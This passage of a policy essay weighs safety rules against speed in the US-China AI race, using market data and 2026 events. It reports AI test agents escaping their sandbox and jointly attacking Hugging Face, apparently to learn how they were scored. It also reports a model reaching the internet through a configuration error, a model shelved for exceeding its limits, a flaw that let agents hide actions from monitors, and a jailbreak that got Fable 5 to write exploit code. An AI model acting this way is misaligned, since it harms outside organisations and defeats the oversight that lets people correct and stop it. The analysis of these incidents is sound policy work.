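The delay in months is the most useful of these measures for deciding on a safety rule, because the loss from waiting is also measured in time.

### Reports of a widening lead in late 2026

Seven weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence reported its record low, Reuters reported that Chinese developers were falling behind schedule. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It had not done so, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Reuters story as published by The Business Times. Moonshot was also finding it harder to collect answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and had turned to Google's and Meta's.

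The new American rule on chips in overseas data centres could cause longer delays. It covers arrangements that provide more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and gives priority to overseas providers. It usually releases a major model every six months, but if it lost all access to overseas chips, it would expect to need 12 months or more, and its next flagship might not appear until mid-2027. Ahmed says the gap between Chinese and American models could reach nine months.

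These reports rely on unnamed sources, and most of the delay they describe is a forecast. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives existing operators 90 days to obtain licences, so it is very unlikely to have delayed a model by the end of that month. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claimed that it matched models three to four times its size.

Delays at two companies also need not delay China as a whole. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. A rule that cuts off rented chips would hurt many of them at once, but a developer with enough chips in China could take Moonshot's place.

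The controls could also shorten the lead later. A column in the Hindustan Times defends the old policy on overseas data centres because it drew Chinese AI companies away from China's own chipmakers. Moonshot now plans to ask those chipmakers whether it can train on their processors.

### A testing rule against leads of 3, 8 and 18 months

Suppose Congress required eight weeks of tests before the release of each frontier model, and the tests cost 2% as much as the training run, or $500 million for a $25 billion run. None of the rules on Alexander's list makes a developer wait for approval, so an eight-week wait would be a much heavier burden than he had in mind.

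If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth 18 months, the extra 2% sets developers back by about five days. With the eight-week wait included, the rule delays them by about two months, and the wait accounts for more than nine tenths of that.

The effect on the lead over several models depends on whether developers can work on the next model during the tests. If they can, every release comes two months later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't accumulate. If they have to stop, they wait a total of 32 weeks over four models, or about seven and a half months with the extra cost included. The table assumes that China's pace doesn't change.

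| Lead without the rule | Lead if work continues during tests | Lead after four models if work stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 4.5 months behind |
| 8 months | 6 months | Half a month |
| 18 months | 16 months | 10.5 months |

If the American lead is only three months, an advocate of speed has good reason to oppose even the milder version of this rule. An 18-month lead would be large enough for either version. Most estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months, which would be enough for the government to require the tests if work continued during them, but not if it stopped.

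The assumption about China's pace probably overstates how much the rule would shrink the American lead. A Chinese developer that learns from the answers of American models also has to wait for their release, so part of the delay would affect China too. The lead would shrink even less if the rule let companies use a model internally during the tests, because the model could already help with research on its successor. But Congress might not want that exception, since an AI system can escape its developers' control before its public release.

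### Building a lead to spend it on safety

The arithmetic suggests lengthening the lead first and then using some of it for safety, as the 2013 race model predicts a leader will do. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, is one of the best-known advocates of this strategy. In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that democracies must not lose the contest over AI but will have to choose between speed and caution, and between security and liberty. They add that democracies have so far failed to deploy the AI they invent.

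ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* summarises Buchanan's view that an advantage in computing power provides time but not safety, so someone still has to decide how to use that time. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Buchanan also wants the United States to use its advantage for national security, which competes with safety for the same time, as it did in Aschenbrenner's plan.

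Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has cut off China's access to smuggled and rented chips and made distillation harder, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and would make governments afraid to require them. It also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the American lead is large.

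Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, and ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. A more specific weakness is that the recommendations in Anthropic's paper are all about building the lead. In its good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 and nobody has slowed down. A lead over China also would not relieve the pressure between American companies. If OpenAI paused for six months, it could lose its customers to Anthropic or Google even if the best Chinese model were two years behind. The companies can use a national lead to slow down only if they all agree to do so or a government binds all of them.

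The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls a version carried out by the government "Plan B". In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh describes the plan as building a lead of at least a year, developing the most capable AGI that people can still control, and then using up ("burning") the lead while those systems do alignment research. The government would coordinate American projects willing to cooperate and sabotage projects that weren't, including Chinese ones.

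Marsh prefers Plan A, a verified agreement with China to slow development, over Plan B. He thinks the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people would be at most half as large under Plan A. His main objection to Plan B is that it has no good way out of the race. The United States could impose its will on China by force, or hand power to AI systems it may not be able to trust. China could escalate towards war first. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production. Even so, he ranks Plan B above leaving the race to private companies, which he considers the most likely outcome.

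### Will anyone spend the lead?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Several had said a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. American models had stayed months ahead on every general test for a year, yet people kept describing China as catching up.

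Qian argues that even if American models are clearly better, people worry about Chinese robots, electricity or engineers, so the fear doesn't come from the measured gap. Some of these worries have little to do with frontier AI, and a larger lead in models wouldn't remove them.

Congress could set a threshold in advance by passing a law that requires longer safety tests once the American lead reaches, say, nine months. The law would have to specify how the lead is measured, which models are compared and who does the measuring. Otherwise, officials who didn't want to slow down could choose the measure that let them carry on. In the spring of 2026, one respectable measure put the lead at four months and another put it at eight.

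Advocates of the strategy also disagree about when to use the lead. In Situational Awareness and in Plan B, the government saves it until AI does most of the research, because a month of work by thousands of automated researchers should achieve far more than a month of work by people today. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and later led safety work at CAISI, thinks developers should probably slow down now, because they do not yet have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A government that saved its whole lead might therefore have no reliable way to use it.

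### Abiri against the security case for deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the premise that a country can build a lasting lead in AI. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions.

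- **The lead will last.** The gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would give up permanent safeguards for an advantage of a few months.
- **Rules slow innovation.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
- **Being first without safeguards makes a country safer.** He expects deregulation to help hostile states spread disinformation, then to put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally to make countries deploy AGI that they cannot control.

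The evidence for his reply on innovation supports a weaker claim than the one he makes. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This suggests that AI rules would do little harm, as Alexander thinks, but not that they would speed up AI development.

The best answer to Abiri is that he should measure the lead in computing power. His percentages come from an earlier edition of Stanford's index and are a poor guide to how many months separate the two countries. Anthropic argues that computing power is the lasting advantage because developers with more chips can run more experiments and so also find better methods. On this view, Chinese models stayed close because Washington tolerated smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and the lead will grow once it stops them. The delays at Z.AI and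 Moonshot are early evidence for this, though whether they persist won't be clear until at least mid-2027.

But a longer lead would not justify the Regulation Sacrifice. The more months the United States is ahead, the less an eight-week test threatens its lead, so an advocate of speed who accepts Anthropic's answer loses the strongest reason for refusing one. Abiri's position also conflicts with his allies' arguments. Alexander's rules are a small burden partly because the United States has a tenfold advantage, and Buchanan's strategy needs a lead that lasts long enough to use.

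Fast copying would also weaken Abiri's case for regulation by one country. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and publish the weights, an American rule against sharing knowledge about biological weapons protects Americans only for those months, unless China adopts a similar rule.

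## What customers, incidents and pauses showed in 2026

Events in 2026 tested both arguments. If the control argument is right, customers should pay more for AI they can trust, and accidents should delay developers who control their AI poorly. If the speed argument is right, customers should choose whatever is capable, cheap and available, and developers who pause for safety should fall behind those who don't.

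The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, published a version of the control argument in January. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that success will go to the country that builds AI into its factories, hospitals and public services, and that people will resist this unless they trust the technology. They therefore want outside tests of AI systems, a public say in how organisations use them, and money to soften the effect on jobs. But they think China may be years ahead in deployment and trust.

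### Public trust in AI

Their main evidence is the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey. In China, 72% of people said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. They also cite United Nations polling that found the most trust in low-income countries and the least in the richest ones.

These surveys are poor evidence that safety work creates trust. If tests and regulation made people trust AI, trust should be higher in rich countries, which can afford more of both. Klaassen and McDonald attribute China's trust to two decades in which digital payments, healthcare and transport improved daily life for hundreds of millions of people. An advocate of speed could accept that explanation and conclude that the United States should build trust by releasing useful products quickly.

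Klaassen and McDonald would answer that democracies cannot copy China, because people who feel AI has been forced on them can sue, protest and vote. That is plausible, but their article gives no example of a country or company whose customers used more AI because of better safety tests. Slow adoption may also have causes other than distrust. They cite an MIT report in which 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss, and a company has little reason to expand such a project, however safe it is.

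People can also trust an untrustworthy system. In a survey about existential risks, students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Such confidence may speed up adoption, but it doesn't make AI systems easier to correct or stop.

### What companies bought

The surveys covered the public, not the people who choose AI systems for companies. Purchases are better evidence of what those people want. Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between hundreds of models through one interface.

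Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 4.5% of OpenRouter's tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the first half of 2025. From early February 2026, American companies on the platform sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that the share had reached a record 58% by mid-July.

Price explains much of this. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. The crypto company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The startup Lindy AI cut the cost of running its assistant by 90% by switching from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Most corporate work, such as summarising documents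 or answering customers, doesn't need the best model, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out.

Fortune (2026) reported that in August some developers gave enthusiastic reviews to an anonymous model called Ox Alpha, before Z.AI confirmed that it had built the model. Those developers didn't know who had made it, so they can't have chosen it because they trusted its maker.

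However, OpenRouter is only part of the market, and large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. Ramp, which tracks its customers' business spending, found that 6.1% of customers who spent money on AI in July paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms also offer American open models, so the share paying for Chinese ones may be lower.

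Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. OpenRouter's analyst says Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. If that price gap held across every model on the platform, the Chinese models' 58% of tokens would account for only 12% to 36% of spending.

Anthropic is in the opposite position, with about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending. On average, customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for other companies'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company's revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate that would multiply them by 80 in a year, which means they roughly tripled in three months. A source told Reuters that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

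Anthropic's growth doesn't prove that safety sells. The company presents itself as safety-focused, but its models were also among the most capable, especially at programming. Minevich advises companies to use frontier models for their hardest, most regulated and highest-stakes work, and cheap models for the rest. A bank that follows this advice may be paying for ability, reliability or both, and we can't tell which from its bill. A proper test would compare sales of two models with the same ability and price but different safety records, and nobody has published one.

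Some buyers do reject models they don't trust. Regulated Western companies have limited their use of models hosted in China because they worry about where their data goes. But a company can avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It then controls its data and can keep using the model whatever the developer or a government decides, although the model itself may be no safer.

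In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models, including in fully autonomous weapons, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Officials usually use that label only for companies with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge paused the label while the case continued. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use the models it bought, so Anthropic's safeguards made the company a less attractive supplier.

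### The suspension of Fable 5

In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release. On 9 June it released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used, and anyone could buy it. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

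Researchers at Amazon found a way around them. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence, whether in the United States or abroad. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

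A day later, the Beijing company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Zhipu's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed to the openness of his own model.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the jailbreak with Amazon and the government. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

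Anthropic says its tests showed that the jailbreak gave users little they could not get elsewhere. In those tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company had an obvious interest in these findings, but if its tests are right, the suspension did little to keep these abilities from foreign hackers, who could have used Kimi instead.

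### How much GLM-5.2 gained

Vercel, a company that hosts software and gives developers access to AI models, saw developers take up GLM-5.2 faster than any other model it tracked in 2026. In the model's first full week, daily use grew about 27-fold and customer numbers about 80-fold. Average use per customer therefore fell to about a third of its starting level, which suggests that many customers were just trying the model out. Rosenblatt wrote in the essay reprinted by Hindustan Times that GLM-5.2 also passed Anthropic on OpenRouter at one-sixth of the price.

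The suspension probably helped GLM-5.2, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the launch, since a good and cheap new model would have attracted many developers anyway. Developers who lost Fable 5 could have used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 scored almost the same on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, with 75.1 and 74.4. On a harder test, SWE-Marathon, Opus 4.8 scored 26 and GLM-5.2 only 13, according to Zhao's article on a Chinese financial news site, *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*. Developers who chose GLM-5.2 over Opus 4.8 therefore probably cared about price, or feared that Washington would switch off another American model.

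The suspension also seems to account for only a small part of Chinese models' growth on OpenRouter. Their share of American companies' tokens had passed 30% four months before the suspension. It reached 58% in mid-July, after Fable 5 had returned, up from an earlier peak of 46%.

### How each side can use the episode

Advocates of speed can argue that the government's response did more damage than the jailbreak. Washington took away the best American model when weaker models could do the same thing, and it had no power to switch off the Chinese alternatives. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Zhao cites analysts at the Chinese broker Orient Securities who expect customers to care more about whether a model will stay available and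 less about how well it performs, which would favour models that customers can download.

Rosenblatt uses the episode to argue for control. He thinks Trump acted properly on the information he had, but that his only tool was an off switch. Rosenblatt's plan is to remove dangerous knowledge from models before release, and AE Studio developed a training technique for this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It steers knowledge about subjects such as biological weapons into separate compartments of the model during training, and the developer then deletes those compartments. Rosenblatt reports that the deleted knowledge was hard to teach back to these models, whereas older removal methods quickly failed.

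He acknowledges that GRAM hasn't yet been used to train a model with a trillion parameters. It also works better against some dangers than others. Few customers need to know how to make a biological weapon, but programmers need to find flaws in software, which is what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. Deleting that ability would make the model worse at ordinary work. Anthropic's new classifier has a milder form of the same problem, because it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The Decoder notes that users had been complaining even before the change.

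However, the safeguards also made Anthropic money. The company was willing to sell Fable 5 to everyone but offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. This is better evidence for the control argument than Anthropic's total revenue, because the two versions differed mainly in their safeguards. But Anthropic chose that restriction itself, and a less cautious developer could have sold a model like Mythos 5 to everyone unless a government stopped it.

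The most useful lesson, which both sides could accept, is that a government should judge how severe a jailbreak is before deciding how to respond. Anthropic and its partners have started to draft a common severity scale. It measures how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. With such a scale, a government could have demanded a repair within two weeks and left the model running in the meantime. The companies that release the models shouldn't be the only ones to apply the scale, since each has an interest in rating its own jailbreaks as minor.

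The timing of a safety check matters too. If the government had tested Fable 5 for 18 days before its release, customers would only have had to wait for it. Instead, the government stopped it after release, which interrupted the work of people who had begun to rely on it and gave them a reason to doubt every other American model.

Access controls may also have kept Moonshot from collecting Fable 5's answers for the 18 days that the model was suspended. In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had used such answers to help train its next model, Kimi K3. But the government had ordered the suspension because of the jailbreak, and Moonshot could start collecting again when Fable 5 returned.

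### Agents that attacked real organisations

The summer's more serious incidents involved AI agents that acted against outsiders without being asked. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well two frontier models could hack, so it had switched off many of their normal safeguards. A closed test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out.

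The nonprofit METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. This delay matters as much to the control argument as the escape does, because people can stop an AI system only if they know what it is doing.

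Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, the earliest of them in April. Another incident that summer involved a Medicare portal, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

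It matters whether a model escaped during a test or while working for a customer. The Harvard economist who discusses the Hugging Face attack in Business Standard accepts that experts could call it unrepresentative, because OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards and the models caused no serious harm. Customers normally use models with those safeguards in place. The Anthropic breaches also happened during tests, and the September incident happened while OpenAI was training an unreleased model.

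These were tests, but that is only partly reassuring. Developers sometimes have to switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do, and they rely on the closed environment to protect everyone else. That environment failed in July. The problem could grow, since each new model will probably be better at finding a way out.

### How much time the pauses cost

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

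OpenAI paused again after the September incident, this time halting both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

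Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

| What stopped | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 18 days in June | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks in August | OpenAI |
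| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models | 11 days in September | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | OpenAI |

By December, the training OpenAI had stopped in these pauses had been running again for two months, without internet access for the models. The announcement about resuming work covered training and internal use, but not the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

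Adding up all the pauses in the table would overstate the delay, because some overlapped and each stopped a different part of the work. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning total 25 days. If each of those days had shortened the United States' lead by a day, a lead of four to eight months would have shrunk by between a tenth and a fifth.

The real loss was probably smaller. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, between the two pauses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts that OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and two days later revealed that an even stronger unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' most famous open problems. A pause at one company also doesn't stop the others. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI's training was paused.

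GPT-6.1 Astra could prove the most expensive delay, because OpenAI had paid to develop a model that it then decided not to sell.

### Would better control have saved this time?

Poor control delayed leading American developers in 2026. OpenAI paused because its agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them, and it shelved a product for exceeding its limits. Mowshowitz had argued in 2025 that spending more on security and alignment would help the United States move faster. The events of summer 2026 made his argument more plausible, since he had previously been able to point only to possible accidents.

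An advocate of speed can reply that caution caused the delays. The agents didn't damage OpenAI's computers or prevent it from training models. The company chose to stop, and a rival that cared less about such incidents could have carried on. This argument holds for the pauses in the short run, but it is less convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, because few companies would give their passwords and accounts to an agent that may ignore its limits. A developer that ignored repeated attacks on other organisations would also risk lawsuits and a much longer stoppage ordered by a government.

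It is harder to judge whether earlier spending would have prevented the incidents. The best evidence that it would have helped comes from OpenAI's September pause, when the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its own research systems. The agents found services that OpenAI had set up wrongly and previously unknown software flaws, and the company fixed these within 11 days. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, so other organisations benefited too. OpenAI could have tried a similar exercise before July. It might have found fewer weaknesses with the models it had then, but it would probably have found some of the mistakes in its own settings.

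On the other side, extra effort repeatedly fell short. OpenAI moved resources to safety in August, but another model got onto the internet in September. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within days of the launch. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

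Spending more on known security measures might therefore have prevented some incidents without solving the underlying problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If he is right, developers could not have bought some of what they needed in July, because it did not yet exist. That supports funding research on control, but it also means nobody can promise how much time the research will save.

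There is also little sign that Chinese developers overtook anyone during the pauses. Their share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter reached its record in July, before OpenAI stopped any training, and low prices explain it better than American delays do. Epoch's November estimate of the gap was still within the range from the spring. The American pauses were brief and came when China's leading companies were short of chips, so they provide little evidence of how far a six-month pause would set American developers back.

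## Whether control is to be won against China or shared with it

Advocates of the control argument see control of AI as something the United States can win, and some add that China is trying to win it too. In June 2025 Rosenblatt wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "China understands the value of alignment". His most concrete evidence was an $8.2 billion fund that China had announced in January and that he described as "dedicated to centralized AI control research".

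### The $8.2 billion fund

China did set up a fund of that size in January 2025, but its purpose is to invest in companies. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) lists its registered business as private equity investment, investment management and asset management. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) reports that Zhang Jianhua, the industry-ministry official who oversees the fund, told a conference in Shenzhen that it would buy stakes throughout the AI supply chain, in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. He singled out AI that works in the physical world, often through robots. Neither account mentions research on control, safety or alignment.

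Almost all the money came from the third phase of China's "Big Fund", which ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* credits with shaping the country's chip industry. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the AI fund will invest over 13 years and aims to "invest early, invest small". Spread evenly over that period, the money comes to about $630 million a year for a whole industry. Some of it may reach a company that works on safety, since "algorithms" is a broad heading. But Rosenblatt cites no source for his description of the fund, and the official in charge of it describes it differently.

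Rosenblatt also points to Ernie, a chatbot that the Chinese company Baidu designed to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values". Ernie reportedly beat ChatGPT on some Chinese-language tasks, but a Chinese company has other reasons to do well in Chinese. A chatbot's obedience to political rules about what it may say also doesn't show that anyone could stop an AI agent that had escaped.

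The premises of the control argument do not depend on the fund. If control makes AI more useful, the United States gains from it whether or not China is trying to achieve it first. But without a competing Chinese programme, the argument is much less urgent, and it is easier to ask whether the United States should share what it learns.

### What China has done about control

Chinese diplomats have taken up AI safety at several international meetings. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance said he hadn't come to talk about safety, China presented a network of organisations that test models and work on risks such as fraud. The China analyst Paul Triolo, who attended, describes the meeting in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation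 Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit in South Korea.

This is a competition to write the world's rules for AI, which Washington also wants to do. It doesn't show that China is ahead, or trying to get ahead, in making AI systems obey.

China's binding rules have mostly dealt with what content AI systems may produce and how companies label it. In September 2026 Beijing published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document. According to Thorbecke, this version explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. Wang Ruomeng, of China's main economic planning agency, said no company, industry or country could solve the problem of AI safety alone.

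Chinese companies started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. She then lists what changed in the autumn:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with tests by independent outsiders, the first major Chinese AI company to do so.
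- DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

Only the DeepSeek assessment is clearly about loss of control. The measures at Moonshot and Alibaba mainly make it harder for people to misuse a model. Thorbecke doesn't give the test results, and a company can publish a long report on a model that did badly. A safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University did report results from testing five leading open-weight models. It found that the basic ingredients of losing control were already present and could be measured.

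Researchers disagree about what the Chinese government wants from AI. Johnson (2025) says in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that AGI is a top-priority project for the Party's technology planners. If the project succeeds, he expects AGI models to be tied to the Party-state, which would shape how developers align them and what China exports. His examples include a Beijing institute for general AI founded in 2020 with city and ministry backing.

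In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

Both could be right, since China's government can want AGI that serves the Party without trying to build superintelligence first. If Johnson is right, China is competing over whom advanced AI obeys. That is a reason for Americans to care who leads, but it isn't evidence that Beijing is funding better control methods to overtake the United States.

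### Which methods to keep and which to share

A method of controlling AI gives a country an advantage over its rival if it lets the country do more with its AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 people qualified to check the work of AI agents, and each can check 20 pieces of work a day. If one piece in ten needs a check, the agents can complete 200,000 pieces a day. If better training makes the agents more reliable and only one piece in 50 needs a check, the same people can supervise a million. A rival with the same staff and the old method can supervise only a fifth as much work until it learns the new method.

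Containment is different, because an escaped system can harm people in any country. Suppose the United States and China each face a 4% chance a year that an AI system escapes from a laboratory and causes serious damage abroad, and that American researchers find a way to cut that chance to 1%. The table shows the chance of at least one such escape in a year, if the two risks are independent.

| Who uses the better method | Chance of at least one escape a year |
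|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.8% |
| Only the United States | 5.0% |
| Both countries | 2.0% |

In an example with invented numbers, keeping the method secret would leave Americans with two and a half times the risk they would face if they shared it. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that an escape from one company's test can in fact reach outsiders.

During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that make it harder for anyone to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The locks made an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely, which was in America's interest, and they didn't make Soviet warheads more powerful. Rendall and colleagues, who recount this history, argue that a country that finds a solution to alignment has a similar reason to share it, since no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

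Alignment is harder to share safely than a lock, because the same method can make AI both safer and more productive. A monitor that reliably catches an agent trying to escape also reduces the number of human checks needed, so giving it to China would make Chinese AI more productive too. China might also use the extra safety to race faster. The United States could still share tests for dangerous behaviour and the general design of a containment system while keeping its own software and training data. It should be slower to share lists of unfixed weaknesses, which attackers could use.

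Secrecy may not preserve a lead for long. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A training method for reliable agents is probably closer to o1's methods. If so, its military or commercial advantage would last months, while the protection gained by sharing a containment method would last as long as both countries used it.

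### Objections to a contest over control

Arbel and Tokson object to the very idea of an AI race. Like Scott, they point out that AI has no finish line, and they think any lead is temporary because rivals copy the leader. They conclude that the only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary lead to disable China for good, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should say so publicly.

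In response to Brose's argument about compounding, they also doubt that self-improving AI would make a lead permanent, because technologies normally bring diminishing returns and each further gain in AI has taken many times more computing power. But that pattern comes from developers adding computing power to similar methods, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly thousands of automated researchers might find better ones.

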